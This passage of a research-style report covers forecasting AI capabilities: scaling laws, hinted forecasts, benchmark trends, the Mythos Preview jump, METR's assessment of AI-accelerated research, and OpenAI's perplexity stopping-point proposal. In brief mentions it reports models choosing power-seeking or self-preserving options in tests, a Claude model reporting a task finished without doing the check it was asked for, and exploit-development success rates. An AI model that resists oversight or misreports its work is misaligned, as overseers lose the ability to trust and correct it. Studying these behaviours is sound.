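where k, α and c are constants. So they fine-tune small models on several different amounts of data, see where success begins for each amount, and fit the curve. Then they extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

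To test the method, the researchers fitted it to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from various points in its training, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at which the ability would appear was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later copies to measure how early the method could make a prediction. It worked on copies trained with up to 4.3 times less compute than the ability required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gives five to eleven months of warning.

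Even that lead time may be generous, because Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. Under the round-number scaling law used earlier, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would need more than five times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1. Many of their errors were much smaller than the limit, but a forecast that barely passed could be wrong by more than the whole lead time. They also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of coding problems at about 325 billion parameters, which nobody could check because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

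A newer method helps small models by showing them part of the answer. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, take a worked solution to each problem and reveal a fraction of it, either the opening part or a random selection of words. They then fit one curve to compute and the size of the hint together. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4, and each half of the solution multiplies them by about 20:

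| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 10²² | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Without hints, a tester who had only the first two rows would have to measure the difference between 0.2% and 2%, which a short test could easily miss. The same two models show large differences when given hints. A forecaster can use those differences to estimate both multipliers and work out that the model in the last row will score 50% without hints.

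In 17 of 19 comparisons, forecasts based on hints came closer to the largest model's actual score than ordinary curves did. In one comparison, the two smallest models in a family provided so little information that the ordinary curve predicted a score near 100% when the actual score was 12%. The forecast based on hints was off by 3 points. Across the tests, forecasts based on hints had a median error of 4.3 points, and ordinary curves had a median error of 21.

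The most impressive result used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the small model writes. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 points. This required repeated training runs. When they used only one run for each amount of compute, as the original developers mostly had, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. This fits the evidence that whether a model learns a skill in a particular training run can depend on chance.

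Hints must come from a person or a stronger model that can already do the task. This works for known mathematics problems, and perhaps for reproducing known cyberattacks, but it doesn't help forecast when a model will first do something nobody has done. The 19 comparisons also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence about false alarms, where the curve predicts an ability that never appears.

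### Rare failures after release

A finished model can also surprise its developer simply because many more people use it than tested it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, forecast how the risk grows with the number of requests. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model will respond in a harmful way, even if it didn't do so during the test. They then look at the most dangerous requests in the sample. The formula has the same shape as the Apple law, with the number of requests n in place of compute:

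−ln(p) = B / n^b

where p is the probability of a harmful response to the most dangerous request expected among n. Suppose that p is one in a million for the worst of 100 requests, and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls by a third with each tenfold increase in requests. The formula predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A developer who ran only the first 1,000 requests would probably see no failure at all.

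Jones and colleagues applied this to requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but such forecasts may still distinguish a failure that will probably never happen from one that will happen every week. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions when they varied its instructions.

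The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, which Jones and colleagues did not study. The method also forecasts only an existing model's behaviour, so it can inform a decision about whether to release that model but not whether to train a larger one.

### How well do people forecast AI milestones?

People who forecast what AI will do by a certain date have to predict how much compute will grow, what effect new training methods will have and how scores on a particular test will change. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had been settled by mid-2025,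 and that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

Language models scored much higher than both groups had predicted on the MATH competition problems, on MMLU and on the QuALITY reading test. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, despite their skill at forecasting other subjects.

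Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results a year later. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, but 13 points too low on simple computer use. Their biggest miss, 20 points too low, was on Cybench, which tests cyberattack skills and is the test most closely related to harm. The respondents were different and had to look only one year ahead, so the improvement over 2022 doesn't show that people have become better at forecasting AI.

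Mathematics has since provided a harder test. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Live Science*.

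The event is consistent with a 60% forecast, but its timing should have surprised most of the experts. If they had spread that chance evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the first year only about 4%, and even less if they expected progress to speed up. This is one more case of progress arriving sooner than forecasters expected.

Most of the panel's 2025 forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies had warned of, according to Murphy and colleagues. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its 2025 questions for the first time and also asked when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Nobody can score the longest-range forecasts yet. The record on shorter-range questions is a reason to suspect that the panel is too cautious, though an AI system could excel at mathematics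 and still fall short at other kinds of work.

### Abilities without a test, and training methods that don't exist yet

All the statistical methods extrapolate from scores, so they cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of and therefore nobody has measured in small models. Even Jones and colleagues, who look for behaviour that never appeared in testing, have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. Human forecasters can imagine an ability without a test, but their forecasts are hard to check until someone defines what would count as success.

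Once someone writes a test, researchers can partly fill the gap by running it on older and smaller models to recover the trend they would have seen earlier. This works only if the developers have kept those models, and it comes too late if people discovered the ability when a deployed model used it.

Post-training can also make a forecast wrong, by an amount that depends on the task. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to models straight after pretraining, and warn that further training can change the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models score close to the best post-trained models with the same compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, so a forecast based on pretrained models would be roughly right about knowledge. But pretrained models score far below the best post-trained models on competition mathematics and on following detailed instructions, so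 the forecast would be much too low for those tasks.

Forecasters can account for an existing technique if they have results from weaker models that used it. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for models that answered directly and models prompted to reason step by step, and they predicted fairly accurately how much stronger models would gain from the prompting. But in early 2024, someone fitting curves to publicly available models had no data on the reasoning training that OpenAI would introduce that September. Testing more small models would not have helped, because none of them had been trained that way.

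## Did frontier progress jump between 2024 and 2026?

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before. Later reports of a jump are harder to interpret, especially the one that followed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They could reflect another lasting speed-up, a single step upwards, or one company catching up with its rivals.

### Index points and task lengths

Most claims about the pace of progress use one of two measurements. One is a capability index such as the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. To find the trend, researchers keep only the models that beat every earlier one and fit a line through their scores. Index points are hard to interpret by themselves, so it helps to convert them into time. If the line rises 15 points a year, a model 5 points above it is four months ahead of the trend.

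The other is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people usually describe the trend by its doubling time.

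### 2024: a faster trend

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the ECI. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and tried 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1).

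The date of the break is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI's scores suggest why. The record rose by about 17 points in the 15 months before GPT-4, although scores that early are very rough. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later the record was only 1.5 points higher. The slow rate before the break is therefore an average of fast growth and a year of almost none. One could also describe the data as a fast trend with a pause in 2023.

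Epoch AI links the faster progress to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, just after the end of the interval for the break's date. But Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so a sudden rise late in 2024 would move the estimated break to an earlier date. The record did rise suddenly, from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 that December, when OpenAI released the full o1.

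That was partly a one-time jump, but the rate of progress also stayed higher. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, the record rose by 12.7 points a year, still well above the earlier 8.3. Epoch AI did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve fits better than two straight lines. If it does, progress sped up gradually rather than on a particular date.

Time horizons show a similar but weaker change. Epoch AI finds that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. The size of the change depends heavily on a few models, as these figures from its data show:

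| Model | Release | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2.4 seconds | |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 6.4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 3.9 months |

The large acceleration suggested by the last figure is uncertain. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Claude Opus 4.5, so the model's confidence interval runs from under two hours to over 20. At the bottom of that interval, the doubling time since o1-preview would be 6.3 months, almost the same as before.

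### August 2025: bigger runs without a leap

By the summer of 2025, several developers had trained much larger models, so people could check whether scale alone produces a jump. In August, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observed that scale had not produced a very large one.

In Epoch AI's data, larger models and those trained with more compute did not always score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Grok 4 scored 147.4 when it came out in July 2025, slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro from the month before. In August, GPT-5 scored 150.0 with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model yet, had scored 137.2 in February, about 5 points below the smaller o1.

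These comparisons do not isolate the effect of compute, because some developers get more from the same compute than others. The compute figures are also rough, and GPT-5's could be three times too high or too low. Still, a developer could multiply its compute many times over and end up close to the existing trend. This is evidence against forecasts that the next large training run will suddenly produce a far more capable system. It is still consistent with a lasting speed-up from better methods, since the record kept rising quickly throughout this period.

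### April 2026: how far ahead was Mythos Preview?

The strongest claim of a jump concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured it with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and kept only the models that advanced its own frontier. It then fitted one line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the second slope divided by the first.

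Anthropic's range of ratios, 1.86 to 4.3, comes from placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The range is wide mostly because of how the method works. Suppose that progress follows a line with slope b until the break, and that t years later a new model lands g points above that line. The model has gained b × t + g points since the break, so:

slope ratio = (b × t + g) / (b × t) = 1 + g / (b × t)

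Since g / b is how far ahead of trend the model is, measured in time, this simplifies to:

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend) / (months since the break)

Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or about one month ahead.

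| Where the break is placed | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio for a model 5.1 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| One year earlier | 12 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's published ratios differ somewhat from these, partly because Anthropic refits the early line for each breakpoint. But the same lead of about five months can look like a fourfold acceleration or a modest one depending on where the analyst puts the break, so the lead in months describes the result better than any single ratio.

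One model above the trend line can't show whether the line has become steeper, so later models are better evidence. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled in April, its best model in September would have been about 11 points above the old line, compared with about 6 points if there had been a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not set new records. In May, Anthropic scored them at 154.1 and 155.5 on a smaller set of tests, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend line. It scored 162.1, which Anthropic could not statistically distinguish from the 161.3 of Claude Mythos 5, released in June. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored above the old trend line by about the same margin as other recent Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos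 Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

The scores fit that conclusion. On the September version of the index, Anthropic's best score rose 2.5 points in 12 weeks, from 159.5 with Mythos 5 to 162.0 with Mythos 5.1. It would have risen 3.1 points at the old rate and 6.3 at double that rate. But the confidence interval for each score is about 10 points wide, because few benchmarks are still hard enough for these models, so three months of scores could not rule out a moderately faster rate.

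Mythos models belong to a new, larger class than Anthropic's Opus models, which may explain a one-off gain. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview's lead was probably due to its size, because the next Opus model was almost exactly on the trend line. Opus 5 later matched the larger model, which complicates this explanation. It may have benefited from what Anthropic learned while building the Mythos models, in which case a jump that began with size could have spread to smaller models.

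Anthropic's trend line also includes only its own models, and a company that has fallen slightly behind can rise above its own trend just by catching up. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about a month after the announcement, compares Mythos Preview with models from every major developer. Running Epoch AI's published code on the available scores gives an ECI of about 160.4, which is roughly one month ahead of the overall trend. A version with more benchmarks puts it two months ahead. The uncertainty ranges extend from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

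A simpler calculation gives much the same answer. Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 154.0 in November 2025. At 15.5 points a year, the record would have reached 159.9 by the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the analysis, other models enter the trend on the day they become generally available, but Mythos Preview enters on the day of its announcement. Part of its small lead may be due to that difference.

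Mythos Preview was a substantial level jump for Anthropic and probably a small one for AI as a whole. The jump relative to Anthropic's earlier models is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether one developer's next model might surprise its own safety team, while the jump for AI as a whole is more useful for forecasting what the best available AI will be able to do.

### A larger jump in cyberattack skills

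An average across many subjects could hide a bigger jump in one, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

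*How good is Mythos?* puts the lead in cyber at under one month and finds the two models essentially tied. Both analyses used public data, but the data changed between them. Some of the earlier tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Several benchmarks were also nearly too easy to separate the two models, and harder ones appeared in the meantime. *How good is Mythos?* relies most heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview was on trend, but Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated. Epoch AI's estimate is better because it includes tests hard enough to reveal a large gap.

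The jump was clearest in developing exploits. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives crashes from Firefox's JavaScript engine, running without the browser's outer protections, and must turn one into a working attack. The attack succeeds if it runs code of the model's choosing, and partial control earns half marks.

| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% |
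| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The four models improve fairly evenly when partial credit is given, but the last is far ahead of the rest when only full exploits count. This is again the effect of all-or-nothing scoring, though here the stricter score is the one that matters to a victim. A tester who saw the steady rise in partial control would have known that full exploits were coming, but not that their rate would go from 9% to 71% between two models available in the same spring.

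Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them. Across 21 notable organisations, including partners that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, reports of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

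### November 2026: METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic interpreted its own data as a single step up, but METR, an outside group, later found signs of a more lasting change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

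METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already falls mostly after the 2024 break, so this would be a second speed-up on top of the first. The main evidence is the AECI, and Bot Mutiny reports these estimates of the pace since October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
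|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The slope-ratio formula shows how this differs from Anthropic's account. If Anthropic's only departure from trend had been a lead of about five months, the ratio a year after the break would be about 1.4. A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic gained nearly 11 extra months of progress in a year, which is hard to explain with Mythos Preview alone. METR also reviewed results for unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), so it had information that buyers of Anthropic's products did not. Even so, the lowest estimates in the table are compatible with a single jump.

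METR offers two explanations for why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, though it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy gives as an example of dramatic acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees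 with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying the confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that progress sped up than for the claim that AI caused most of the speedup.

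### One speed-up per laboratory?

A competing interpretation is that each laboratory's progress speeds up once, when it scales up reinforcement learning. A developer that uses a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can increase the former tenfold in a single generation while slightly less than doubling its total training compute. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 was near that one-tenth ratio, while a slide from Grok 4's launch implied that xAI was already using equal amounts of compute for both.

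If this reading is right, each company's trend should bend upwards at a different time and then return to a slower rate. Anthropic's trend bending after the industry's would fit this pattern, as would the smaller ratio METR found when it included every developer. The reading fits less well with METR's judgement that AI assistance now explains most of the acceleration, although that is the judgement with the least public evidence. Scores from 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations, because a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would fade as the budget became the limit, whereas a gain from AI assistance should last or grow as models improve.

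### Do tasks at work get longer too?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, objects that the tasks AI completes inside companies are far shorter than extrapolated time horizons would suggest. Time-horizon tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to check success, but real work often has neither. In one example from Anthropic's staff, a user asked Claude Opus 4.8, during a three-day session, to run a scan and check that the resulting bill was correct. The model solved several technical problems to get the scan running and reported that it had finished, but did not check the bill.

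METR found a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1 before its release. It reported in Anthropic's September system card that the model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where every attempt produces a clear score, but was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

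Naam's objection is a strong reason not to read a time horizon literally. A 40-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand a model a week's work and get it back finished. The objection is weaker when applied to the rate of progress. If the tasks a company can delegate are always a tenth as long as the measured horizon, their length still doubles just as often, and with a doubling time of four months it trails the horizon by about 13 months. If the gap is growing, a forecast based on the horizon would be wrong by much more, and finding that out would take repeated measurements of real work.

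### Can a smooth trend predict its own end?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a smooth trend can itself be a reason to expect a break. If models improve steadily at research, they will eventually do a large share of the work of improving AI. Progress should then speed up, because the earlier rate was set when humans did nearly all the research, and each improvement would now speed up the next. The argument requires only that models keep getting better at a kind of work they already do, not that anyone makes a surprising discovery.

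Whether the gains compound depends on two quantities. Suppose that each step of progress makes research s times faster, but also makes the next step d times harder because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Each step then takes d / s times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and s is 1.5, the next ones take:

| Step | d = 1.25 | d = 1.5 | d = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
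| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 12 months | 25 months |

In all three columns AI speeds up research by half at every step, but progress accelerates only in the first. In the middle column AI keeps the trend straight, so progress can follow a straight line even when AI is contributing to it. Anthropic made a similar point in September, describing its use of AI as a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress.

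The main objection is that ideas have to be tested in experiments, which use scarce computing power however quickly someone writes the code. If running experiments takes half of a project's time, even infinitely fast help with the other half can only double the pace. In April, Anthropic surveyed technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that this less than doubled overall progress, and that a doubling would take productivity gains about ten times larger.

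Greenblatt's estimate is considerably higher, at about 1.75 times the normal pace for the same fourfold gain. The difference comes down to an exponent. Suppose that:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^a

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the exponent a is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. Greenblatt's estimate implies that a is about 0.40, so a sixfold gain would be enough to double the pace. METR's November guess implies that AI had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. That would take a productivity gain of more than 20-fold with Anthropic's exponent of 0.19, but only a little over fourfold with Greenblatt's 0.40. METR's guess therefore suggests that compute is a weaker bottleneck than Anthropic calculated, unless staff became far more productive between April and October.

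The survey is weak evidence for either calculation. METR suspects that staff overestimated how much Mythos Preview helped them. Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, and found that each contribution was real but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought. If the true productivity gain was below fourfold, METR's guess about AI's share is harder to explain with either exponent.

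According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, less than a year away. Mowshowitz also allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. A year of data from one company can't show whether the difficulty of research is rising more slowly than AI is speeding it up. A forecaster who takes Cotra's argument seriously should still use the current trend for the next few months, but give a wider range of dates for anything later, extending it more on the early side.

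## Can pretraining loss tell us when new abilities will arrive?

Pretraining loss can help a developer forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. It is much less useful for predicting which abilities the model will have or when they will arrive. This difference began to matter for policy in November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures for its models and proposed that AI developers use loss to agree on when to stop. The proposal relies on both descriptions of AI progress, because it treats loss as regular enough to be a common measure and the abilities that come with lower loss as uncertain enough to justify waiting.

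### OpenAI's figures and proposal

The proposal comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

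OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss figures below come from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are derived from them.

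| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports the same losses for the three models and notes that OpenAI did not name the third. Small differences in loss add up over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70, the probability a model gives to a particular 100-token stretch of code rises about 400-fold.

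Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. According to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki's post appeared just as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry.

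### Five months or nearly three years?

Two days after the post, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

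The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to when OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range:

| Rate of fall | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.156 a year | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

Counting from the date of the post, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in August 2029 at the old rate and in April 2027 at the new one. A forecaster in January 2026, with more than three years of data, would have chosen the old rate.

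That rate also averages over very uneven progress. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and then hardly moved for years. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4 nearly three years earlier. The estimated acceleration also depends on how the early trend line is drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times the old rate.

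The new rate can't last for long either. It would take the loss from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how low the loss on this code could go, so outsiders can't say when the fall will slow. A forecast in calendar time also assumes that developers keep training models. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September.

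### Why did the loss start falling faster?

OpenAI may have put off making its pretraining runs bigger and then done it all at once. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, during a period when frontier compute was growing fivefold a year. Under the round-number scaling law used earlier, a developer whose compute grows that fast every year sees its loss fall steadily. Under the same law, a developer that keeps its compute fixed for three years and catches up in the fourth sees no change in its loss for three years, and then the reducible part falls by nearly half.

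A catch-up of this kind would be a one-time jump, so extrapolating the new rate would be a mistake. It would be better to use the average rate since GPT-4. Over those 3.7 years the loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.041 a year. At that rate OpenAI would reach 0.70 in the spring of 2028.

Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had not fallen behind on pretraining would have had less to catch up on.

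Another possibility is that the bend comes from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, partly because OpenAI measures loss on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's worry. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, so models that were good at predicting code were generally good at predicting other text too. This makes a pure artefact less likely, but it can't rule one out at OpenAI, whose training data and test set are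 both private.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the older part of the curve. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If a newer one splits it into 900 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, pretraining improved more between those two models than the graph shows. Correcting the figures would then make the flat part of the curve steeper, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

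AI may also have helped OpenAI find better training methods. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and something similar could be happening at OpenAI. The timing makes this a weaker explanation for the start of the fall, because OpenAI would have had to plan its February 2026 model in 2025, when AI was much less useful for research. Pachocki also expects the main effect to come later. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

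OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a graph of the losses against training compute instead of dates, which Raschka (2026) asks to see in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI has simply used more compute. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found better methods or data. The graph would not show whether people or AI systems found these improvements.

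Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, also takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued. They do show that the plateau Sutskever described in late 2024 was temporary, at least at OpenAI. But his description was fairly accurate at the time, because OpenAI's loss had barely changed for a year and a half.

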